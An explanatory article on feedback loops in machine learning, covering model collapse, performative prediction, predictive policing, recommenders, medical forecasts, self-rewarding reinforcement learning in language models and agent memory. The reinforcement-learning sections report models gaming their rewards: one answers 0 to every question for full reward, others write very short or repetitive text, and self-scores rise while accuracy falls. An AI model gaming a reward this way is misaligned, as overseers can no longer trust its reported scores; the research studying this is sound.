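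How much real data is needed to prevent model collapse remains unsettled. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of real data appear insufficient, although enough human data can prevent collapse. The source of the synthetic text also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model trained entirely on another model's output can remain stable if the other model learns only from stable sources, but instability spreads from any model with no stable source to the models that learn from it, directly or through other models.

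### Mixed and filtered data in 2025 and 2026

The largest test of mixed data found a clear benefit from some synthetic text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. Some of the text came from the web, and the rest from a language model that either rephrased web pages or wrote textbook chapters on given keywords. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was usually about 30%.

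Kang and colleagues found that training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on web text, and training on model-written textbook chapters alone was notably worse. This is probably because a rephrased page keeps the content of what a person wrote, while a chapter written from keywords depends on what the model has already learned. The results contradict the claim that any synthetic data must make a model worse. They do not test a feedback loop, because the researchers trained only one generation on the synthetic text.

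In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran a loop with filters to remove bad data. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on the selection. One kind of filter applied fixed outside checks, such as whether a program compiles, meaning the computer accepts it as valid code. The other kind used the model's own scores. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the problems in HumanEval+, a programming test, with the better-performing filter of each kind.

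| Model | At the start | No filter | Outside check | Model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B parameters) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended far below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but these figures only partly support that, because filtering by the models' own scores worked best for three of the four models. On a second test, MBPP+, two models did best with no filter. The outside checks were also weak, since a program can compile and still fail to solve the problem.

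In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, self-scoring failed to filter out programs that didn't run. Of the programs the model rated highest, 32.0% ran successfully, compared with 33.4% of unfiltered programs and 89.8% of those that passed the compile check. In the clearest case, the model's scores for its own programs rose from round to round while its programs solved fewer problems. Song and colleagues also proved that if a model gives all its output the same score, filtering by that score is identical to not filtering.

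## What happens when predictions change the next training data?

A bank's model estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The larger repayments make a default more likely. If the applicant defaults, the bank records it and trains its next model on that record. The record is correct, unlike the labels from the filter that misfiled Ms Okafor's mail, but it partly reflects the high rate the bank charged because of the earlier model's prediction.

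*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. This influence can make the prediction more or less accurate. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, the extra expense makes default more likely. A forecast that a road will be clear can instead draw enough drivers to congest it.

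### Stable models and best models

In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, each model, described by its parameters θ, produces its own data distribution, D(θ). Retraining means collecting data while the current model is in use, fitting the model with the lowest average error on those data, deploying it, and repeating the process. A model is performatively stable if it is a fixed point of retraining, meaning that retraining returns the same model. No other model would have better predicted the data it produced.

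One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A model that forecasts 70% raises the chance to 74%. The retrained model forecasts 74%, which raises it to 74.8%. Retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast and the coin agree. The feedback factor is 0.2, so the forecast's distance from 75% shrinks from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

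A model that forecasts 83.3% has a lower error than the stable model. With that forecast, the coin lands heads 76.7% of the time. The forecast is nearly 7 points too high, but the coin has become more predictable, so the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively optimal, which means only that it has the smallest prediction error. It achieves this partly by pushing the coin towards heads. For a bank or a hospital, the most predictable outcome may not be a good one.

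Retraining is certain to converge to a single stable model if

ε × L / γ < 1.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. L limits how sharply the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change. The curvature γ measures how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from the best fit. If the error rises steeply, a small shift in the data moves the best fit only slightly. The whole expression is an upper limit on the feedback factor. When the model has little influence on the data, the stable model is also close to the optimal one, because the distance between them is at most proportional to ε / γ.

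Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In their simplest example, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower. When a model predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so the next model predicts 0. The outcome is then 1, and the predictions alternate forever. Outcomes jump like this wherever people act on a cutoff, such as when a school offers extra help to students who score below a certain mark.

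Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by letting the system choose at random among several models. In the same example, a system could predict 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half, so half the outcomes would be 1 and half 0. Its average squared error would be 0.2601. The best single prediction for those outcomes would have had an error of 0.25, which is only slightly lower, so the mixture is almost stable. Farina and Perdomo prove that a mixture of successive models approaches stability however the world responds, provided that the learning method's average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. This is useful because a single stable model may not exist, and even if one does, finding it can be computationally intractable when predictions strongly influence outcomes. But stability means only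 that retraining has nothing left to correct, and the mixture in the example still predicts each outcome no better than a coin toss.

### When the model's influence is strong

On many platforms the influence is strong, because people mostly watch what the platform puts in front of them. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with the highest predictions most prominently. The average watch time is αf* + βf. The stable signal f* is the part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and α is its weight. The deployed model's prediction is f, and β is the strength of its influence. The platform fits its next model to the observed watch times, with a penalty δ that favours smaller predictions. The result is

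next model = (αf* + βf) / (1 + δ).

The feedback factor is β / (1 + δ), and the fixed point is αf* / (1 + δ − β). The table applies the equation to a video whose stable signal is 10 minutes and whose first prediction is 30 minutes, with α = 0.1 throughout.

| Influence β | Penalty δ | Feedback factor | Prediction after 10 rounds | After 22 rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 17 | 12 | Settles at f*, 10 minutes |
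| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 40 | 52 | Rises by a minute each round |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 212 | 1,927 | Diverges |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 3.5 | Settles at f*/3, about 3.3 minutes |

In the first row, quality has only a tenth of the weight in any round, but it determines the result. The error inherited from the first model shrinks by 10% a round, falling to a tenth of its size in about 22 rounds, while quality affects the result in the same direction every time. In the last row, the prediction of 3.3 minutes is below both the 5 minutes that visitors now watch the video and its stable signal of 10. But retraining shrinks the predictions for all videos in the same proportion, so the platform still ranks them correctly.

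If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Hardt proves that the ranking then converges to the stable signal's ranking for any positive β, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction from that signal. Each round multiplies the error in direction by at most β / (α + β), which is about 0.92 when α is 0.1 and β is 1.2. The same reasoning also applies to language models trained on a mixture of human and generated text.

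These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. The stable signal must have some weight, because if α is zero and β is 1, every model reproduces itself, whatever it predicts. There must also be enough data to remove sampling noise, and every kind of item must keep appearing in the data. Finally, the equation makes influence proportional to the prediction, which cannot hold for very large predictions, such as a watch time of 1,927 minutes for one video.

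The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the model influences all items equally. Hardt shows that when it does not, the fixed point need not be proportional to the stable signal. For example, suppose two videos have stable signals of 10 and 8 minutes, but promotion helps the second slightly more, with a β of 0.95 instead of 0.9. Without a penalty, retraining settles on predictions of 10 minutes for the first and 16 for the second. The platform then ranks the weaker video first, and further retraining does not correct the order. A penalty of 0.5 happens to restore the correct order, with predictions of about 1.7 and 1.5 minutes, because it reduces the effect of the difference in influence.

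A stable signal is also not necessarily good. If a misleading title holds viewers' attention wherever the platform places the video, the title's effect is part of f*, so the retrained model will learn it.

### Police patrols and recorded crime

Police discover no crime on streets where they are never sent. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this problem with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day a ball is drawn and put back, and its colour decides where the only officer goes. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The aim is for each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

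If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start, though it ought to be even. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second neighbourhood eventually gets all the patrols, with probability 1. The balls added to the urn represent discovered crimes, and the number of these depends on how often the officer visits as well as on how much crime there is.

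Residents also report crimes, and their calls come from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer is, so the reports are an outside signal. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run split of patrols when the urn includes both reported and discovered crimes. With equal weight on each, the neighbourhood with the 11% rate gets 53.6% of the patrols instead of all of them. The correct share is 52.4%, so the reports stop the runaway but leave a small, permanent error.

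The same thing happens with figures based on drug use in Oakland, California, where the busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of the patrols. In simulations that used only discovered crimes, it ended up with all of them. When reported crimes are included too, the formula gives it about 60%. The error is this small partly because residents everywhere in the model report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime.

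Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, the system ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. If 100 patrols are split 90 to 10 and discover a crime half the time in either place, the raw counts average 45 and 5. After the correction, both average 4.5, as they should when the crime rates are the same. Reported crimes don't need this correction because they don't depend on where officers were sent.

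Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Over 300 simulated years, its allocation of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares. With the correction, the allocation fluctuated around the correct shares.

All of this is evidence about models. Ensign and colleagues write that runaway loops have been "empirically shown", but the study they cite, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, is also a simulation. It ran PredPol on Oakland's records and an artificial population of drug users. PredPol's developers published randomised field trials in 2015, but Ensign and colleagues cite that paper for the program's equations and typical use, not as evidence of a loop. The urn model shows that counting discovered crimes can produce a runaway loop, but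 not how often this has happened in a real police force, where commanders can overrule the program and residents' calls make up part of the record.

### Recommendations and sameness

A recommender system faces a similar problem, because it learns most about the items it displays. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each chose one item per round, guided by their own preferences and by the order of the recommendations. The researchers measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped, and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender based on everyone's true preferences. When they trained the system only once, users' choices became slightly more similar than under the ideal recommender, and then the effect faded. When they retrained it every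 round, the excess similarity kept growing, but users did not benefit correspondingly more from their choices. The users who benefited least had generally become the most like their nearest neighbours.

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, compared a recommender that learned from its own recommendations with one that learned from ratings of randomly chosen items. The second still recommended what it predicted people would like, but those recommendations did not affect its training data. Feedback made users' recommendations more alike in a simulation based on real film ratings, but less alike in a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation. Some of the sameness that researchers attribute to feedback may therefore come from the type of model or the amount of data. A recommender that represents people by a few broad tastes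 will give many of them similar recommendations even if it learns from ratings of randomly chosen items.

Krauth and colleagues also tested a correction that gives more weight to ratings the system was unlikely to collect. In its basic form, a rating for an item that had a 10% chance of being recommended counts ten times as much as one for an item that was certain to be recommended. This is the policing correction with weights in place of discarded records. In a test with 3,000 simulated users, the correction reduced the average squared error of the predictions from 2.00 to 1.82. It also reduced sameness in the simulation where feedback had increased sameness.

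A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making everyone's combined choices less varied. Suppose three shoppers buy only tea, only coffee and only cocoa. If a recommender persuades all three to switch to coffee and vitamins, each now buys two products instead of one, but the shop sells two products instead of three. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern when they simulated two years of shopping, starting from the real purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and retraining the recommender every month. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a shopper picks from the recommended list, from 0 to 100%. They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if a few items dominate.

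As adoption rose, the average individual's coefficient fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender, meaning that people spread their purchases more evenly. But for most recommenders, the coefficient for the whole shop rose, as sales concentrated on popular items. Full adoption of a recommender called LightGCN more than doubled the similarity between shoppers, while full adoption of NeuMF, the most accurate recommender tested, reduced it by a third.

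*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, again found that individuals generally ended with more varied choices at higher adoption rates. But at a fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell steadily from month to month with all eight recommenders. Heavy use of recommendations made people's choices more varied at the start, and those choices then narrowed. The 2025 result compared only the end points, so it could not show this decline.

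The recommender may not be responsible for all of that decline. Diversity fell at a similar pace at every adoption rate tested, including zero. When the simulated people choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider are ones they have often chosen before, so their own habits could narrow their choices even without recommendations. The effect on collective diversity depended on the setting. With Amazon data, full adoption of one recommender raised the coefficient for the whole shop from 0.71 to 0.95. With listening records from the music service Last.fm, the changes were much smaller.

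Field experiments with real customers are inconclusive. Barlacchi and colleagues report that controlled experiments by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar at an online retailer found that individual diversity rose while collective diversity fell, as in the 2025 simulation. They also cite a Spotify field experiment by David Holtz and others as evidence that recommendations reduce the variety of what people listen to. Experiments on live platforms usually cover short periods, so they measure the effect of recommendations better than the effect of years of retraining on the results.

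### Forecasts that doctors act on

A medical forecast can lead doctors to prevent the event it predicts. In an invented example, patients in a group each have a 20% risk of a heart attack without treatment, and doctors prescribe a drug whenever the predicted risk is at least 18%. The model correctly predicts 20%, the doctors prescribe the drug, and only 15% of the patients have heart attacks, so the forecast looks too high in the records. A new model trained on these records predicts 15% for similar patients. The doctors stop prescribing, the rate returns to 20%, and the next model predicts 20% again. Perdomo and colleagues found the same alternation with a cutoff at one half.

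Medical researchers have recognised this problem. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), a paper on using prediction models in treatment decisions, cites an article titled "Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…". One remedy is to predict the risk a patient would face without treatment, instead of the risk observed in records where some patients were treated. This requires good data on who was treated, and assumptions about what would have happened to them if they had not been.

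Farina and Perdomo describe earlier research on public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff could receive extra help. They report that students just below the cutoff were more likely to graduate than those just above it. Students so close to the cutoff should be much alike, so the difference suggests that the warning changed the outcome. A model retrained on these records without information about the help would underestimate how much at risk the students below the cutoff had been.

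The opposite case is more dangerous, because the forecast appears to be right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes models that remain accurate while they do harm. In another invented example, a hospital gives all its patients a demanding treatment, and 40% of group A and 80% of group B survive. Without the treatment, 10% of group A and 50% of group B would survive. The hospital then adopts a model that predicts survival, and stops treating patients whose predicted chance is below 50%, to spare them a seemingly pointless burden. Survival in group A falls to 10%.

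The usual checks would not reveal the harm. The model still ranks the two groups correctly, and it separates survivors from non-survivors better than before because the gap between the groups' survival rates has widened from 40 points to 70. Retraining makes matters worse because the new model correctly predicts 10% survival for group A, which gives the hospital even stronger grounds for withholding treatment. The model is performatively stable and accurate, but of every 100 patients in group A, 30 die who would have lived with treatment.

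It isn't reassuring either if the forecasts match the observed rates equally well before and after doctors start using them. In that case, patients with a given score fare the same on average as they did before, so the model has neither helped nor harmed them. To find out whether a forecast helps patients, a hospital has to compare their outcomes with and without it. One way is to give the forecast only to a randomly chosen group of doctors. In the example, such a trial would reveal the extra deaths in group A, which did not show up in the model's accuracy.

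## What happens when a language model rewards agreement with itself?

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers questions, a program gives each answer a reward, and an update makes the rewarded answers more probable. Usually the program rewards answers that match a known solution. When no solution is known, it can instead reward answers that match the model's other answers to the same question. The model's output then feeds directly into its next update, with no borrower, driver or patient in between, and the reward contains no outside signal.

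### Majority vote as a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), trains a model on the very questions it has to answer. For each question, it repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 64 answers, choosing tokens partly at random so that the answers differ.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and takes the most frequent result as the pseudo-label.
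3. The program gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the others.
4. An update makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem many times, and 40% of its answers are 12, 30% are 15, and the rest are scattered. Every answer of 12 earns the reward because 12 is the most common, even if the correct answer is 15. The updated model then answers again, and the most common of its new answers earns the next reward. If all the answers agree, none has an above-average reward, so the rewards no longer change the model.

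The original results strongly support the method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
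| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks other than the one it had trained on. On MATH-500, it improved nearly as much as a copy trained on the same problems with the true solutions. After training, its single answers were right more often than its majority votes had been at the start, which could not have happened if it had merely learned to repeat those votes.

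Some of the improvement may have come from shorter answers instead of better mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average response of a smaller Qwen maths model shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 after training. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have reached it before giving an answer. The gains were also smaller on harder problems, falling from 45 percentage points at the easiest level to 17 at the hardest. Mistral-Nemo, which is not in the table, fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

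Zuo and colleagues explain why training can work even when many votes are wrong. Suppose the solution to a problem is 7, and a model's ten answers are three 5s, one 7 and six other numbers. The vote picks 5, so the three 5s are wrongly rewarded and the 7 wrongly gets no reward. The other six answers are wrong and correctly get no reward, so six of the ten rewards are right even though the pseudo-label is wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, the vote was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were right.

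That 92% is only modestly better than never giving a reward, which would have been right about 87% of the time because the model initially answered about 13% of the questions correctly. And whenever the vote is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong.

### The sharpening formula

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out where these updates lead in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Such training usually aims to maximize reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model, which here is the current model. The optimal model's probability for each answer is the current probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

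Under majority vote, the most frequent result has a reward of 1 and every other result has a reward of 0. The factor is therefore e^(1/β) for the majority and 1 for the rest. If the majority's current share is p, its new share is

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. A share of 0.40 becomes 1.09 / (1.09 + 0.60) = 0.64 after one full update, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. The formula does not depend on the correct answer, so in the earlier example the share of 12 rises from 40% to 93% even if the correct answer is 15, whose share falls from 30% to about 3%.

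When the model is almost certain of one answer, each full update multiplies the remaining share of the other answers by e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 when β is 1. This feedback factor is well below 1, so complete agreement is a stable fixed point, whether the answer is right or wrong. Real training takes only one step towards the formula's value before the model votes again. The winning answer's share still approaches 100%, as He and colleagues show, provided the same answer keeps winning and each step increases its share.

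Taking more samples does not solve the problem. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the wrong one 60% of the time. A vote among 15 samples is wrong about 79% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples about 98% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors caused by an unlucky draw from errors caused by the model's own preference. More samples reduce only the first kind. The second kind is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, because a large wrong majority looks just like a large right one. Their method, which addresses only the first kind, makes smaller changes where the vote is close. It matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 tests.

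### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training with majority vote matched or beat training with the true solutions on three competition tests. As training continued, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Song et al. saw the same divergence when a model scored its own programs.

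The researchers then varied the randomness of the answers, the number of samples, the batch size for each update and the strength of the penalty. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable choices combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. The results also depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps, while more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout the test for a Qwen model already trained on worked reasoning. He and colleagues use the number of steps a model trains before collapsing to estimate how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

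The researchers also compared majority vote with four rewards based on the model's confidence. Each reward failed in a way that followed from how it was calculated.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A result that matches the most frequent one | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from an even spread | Slow decline |
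| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Repetitive text |

The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 35%, and a 100-token response 0.003%. The model can therefore raise its reward by writing shorter responses. The two entropy rewards avoid this by averaging over the tokens, but the model can raise the average by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

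To see what happened to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, using one of the entropy rewards. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong and only became more probable. In two cases, it changed from wrong to right, and in one, from right to wrong. The loop mostly strengthened what the model already preferred, as the formula predicts. However, this test did not use majority vote.

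The model did not collapse, however, when the set of questions was small. With majority vote and 600 training steps, it stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. When the researchers repeated the 32- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds, the model collapsed in every 512-problem run and in none of the 32-problem runs. Training on the 40 problems of a single AMC competition was also stable and improved results on both AMC and AIME.

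Training on a small set of problems did not cause collapse even when the majority votes were wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems where the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, yet the model's scores on AIME and AMC had improved. The proposed explanation is that the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour much. After 600 steps on 512 problems, its output probabilities had moved twice as far from the original model's as they had on 32. Another possible reason is that the model's answers to each of the 32 problems soon agree, after which the rewards have almost no effect. With thousands of problems, there are always some on which its answers still differ.

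### A model that answers zero

The simplest way for a model to agree with itself is to give the same answer to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every maths problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues found a model that did almost exactly this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026).

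Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions and rewarded answers that matched the majority answer among 16 of the model's own samples. The model's test scores rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer to every question and earning full reward.

One question asked how much sugar to add to 100 grams of water to make a solution of a given strength. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another asked for the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction. The model derived the right formula but again answered 0. It could still work out the solutions, but the reward depended only on the final answer, so nothing in the training favoured making that answer correct.

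This is the same kind of collapse as when a classifier labels every photograph "deer". Once every answer is 0, every answer earns the same reward, so the rewards no longer push the model to change. Only a weak penalty for moving away from the original model still pulled it towards its earlier behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues proposed rewarding the reasoning as well as the result. At each step of a response, their method, CoVo, checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to that response's final answer than to the answers in its other responses. In the sugar example, the reasoning points towards 68.4, so a response ending in 0 should score poorly as long as some other response ends in 68.4. But if every response ends in 0, CoVo has no other answer to compare with 0, and each response counts as perfectly consistent. CoVo may therefore help prevent this collapse, but its consistency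 score could not reverse it.

The all-zero model was an extreme case, but failure was common. Of the models that Rahman and colleagues tested with majority vote, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra maths training, improved and stayed stable, and it did so on both maths and science questions. Self-certainty was one of the two slowest rewards to fail in He and colleagues' experiments, but it led to collapse in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried.

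Rahman and colleagues link these failures to reasoning that does not support the model's answers. They trained a small Llama model further on mathematical text, then on worked solutions with full reasoning. Majority vote then improved its results. When the solutions left out the reasoning, majority vote no longer produced such gains. A model's earlier training can therefore determine whether the loop helps or harms it.

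### How wrong votes can cancel out

The sharpening formula treats each question separately, but one update combines many questions and changes weights that all of them share. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that this is why majority vote works as well as it does. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own reward caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions caused the rest. A wrong vote therefore does little harm to its own question, and the overall harm depends on how all the wrong votes in a batch add up.

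If each wrong vote pushes the weights one unit away from the correct direction, 64 wrong votes that push in unrelated directions mostly cancel, leaving a combined push of about √64 = 8 units. If they all push in the same direction, the total is 64 units. The correct signal is largely shared between questions, so in large batches it grows roughly in proportion to the number of questions. Larger batches therefore shrink unrelated errors relative to the correct signal, but not shared errors.

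Wilson and colleagues examined five models before any training. For each model, they compared the direction of the update that majority vote would produce with the direction of the update that the true solutions would produce from the same answers. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, every estimate was between 0.99 and 1.02 after correcting for the chance selection of questions. In the first training batch of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still increased the expected accuracy on 82% of them.

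To test whether the pattern of errors matters more than their number, the researchers flipped some correct rewards. They did this at random in one version, and in the other they flipped about as many by taking rewards away from the longest correct answers and giving them to the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how closely the resulting update followed the correct direction. Values slightly above 1 are due to estimation error.

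| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips only make the update smaller. If a program flips 20% of rewards at random, a correct answer receives 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but the correct answer still receives a higher reward. The length rule instead rewards the same wrong pattern on every question, and at about 30% the update points slightly away from the correct direction.

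Experiments by Rahman and colleagues offer some independent support. The researchers replaced the true solutions to some questions with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is the label a mistaken vote would produce. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with correct labels. At 50%, the Llama models became worse at maths and science, while the Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels.

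Because a model uses the same weights for every problem, training on some problems can correct a wrong majority answer on others. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority vote for 20 steps, then tested it on 134 hard problems it had not trained on. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling the original model would have corrected by chance. This helps explain how Zuo and colleagues' models became more accurate than their own initial majority votes.

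These results are consistent with the collapse that He and colleagues found, since Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted only 20 steps and the collapse took about 1,000 in He and colleagues' most stable setup. Small differences did begin to accumulate within the 20 steps, because the errors in successive updates were slightly aligned and added up faster than unrelated errors would. The majority answer was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems at the start. By step 20, it was right on 77.2% after training with votes and 84.5% after training with true solutions. Qwen models are also a favourable test, since they can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

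Wilson and colleagues expect errors to stop cancelling out when many questions lead to the same misconception, or when a model trains on the same questions so often that its errors build up. The all-zero model fits the first case, because every question on which 0 wins the vote makes 0 more likely on the others. The evidence on repeated questions is less clear. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained on each of its 32 wrongly labelled problems hundreds of times without becoming worse on other tests.

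Using an earlier model for the votes is not an easy remedy. A frozen teacher made image classifiers more stable, but Wilson and colleagues found that in language models, labels from the original model moved the current model much less in the correct direction than its own labels did, even though the original model's labels were nearly as accurate.

### Models that grade their own work

Majority voting is seldom practical for essays or research reports, because they have no single answer to count. The model can instead grade its own work, which can succeed when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote solutions, judged whether each was correct and trained on its own verdicts.

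At around 200 steps, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that its own checks accepted. Accuracy then recovered, and the model continued to solve more puzzles. An instruction-trained version improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and did well with both grading prompts tested. The version without instruction training worked with only one of them, whereas a program that does the arithmetic would not depend on the wording of a prompt.

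Open-ended work has no such easy check, and a model grading its own work is likely to miss the mistakes it made when writing it. A commenter on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that this happens because a grader in effect answers the question again and compares the two answers, which tend to agree when they come from the same model. The commenter expected the same of a person marking their own work.

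In an invented example, a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. When it grades its own answers, it repeats 24 of those mistakes and marks the wrong answers correct. A different model grading the same answers would repeat only six of the mistakes, even though the two models may be equally good at answering the questions.

Even the most capable models still fall short on professional work, so a grader has real faults to find. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from that research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

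If a developer used a model's grades of its own work as rewards, any bias towards its own style could affect every task in the same direction, so it would probably not cancel out as scattered voting errors do. Wilson and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in a separate model trained to score answers, which tended to favour certain kinds of response on every question. The alignment of its updates with the correct direction was 0.98, slightly but measurably short of perfect. Larger batches would not remove this kind of error.

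## What happens to agents that reuse their own memories?

A model's judgment of its own work can also change its later behaviour without any change to its weights. An agent carries out a task, judges how well it went, and saves a lesson in a file or database. When a similar task comes up, a search program retrieves the lesson and adds it to the text the model reads before it starts. The model acts on the lesson, and the agent draws its next lesson from the outcome.

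### How a false lesson survives

In an invented example, an agent maintains a shop's website and runs a set of tests before each change. One morning the tests fail because the database is still starting up. The agent clears the cache (a store of ready-made pages) and reruns the tests. They pass because the database finished starting up during the minute it took to clear the cache. The agent saves the lesson "If the tests fail, clear the cache."

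The same thing happens in the next two tasks, so the lesson has worked three times out of three. The test results are an outside signal, since the agent doesn't mark the tests itself, but they can't reveal the mistake. The tests would also have passed if the agent had simply waited.

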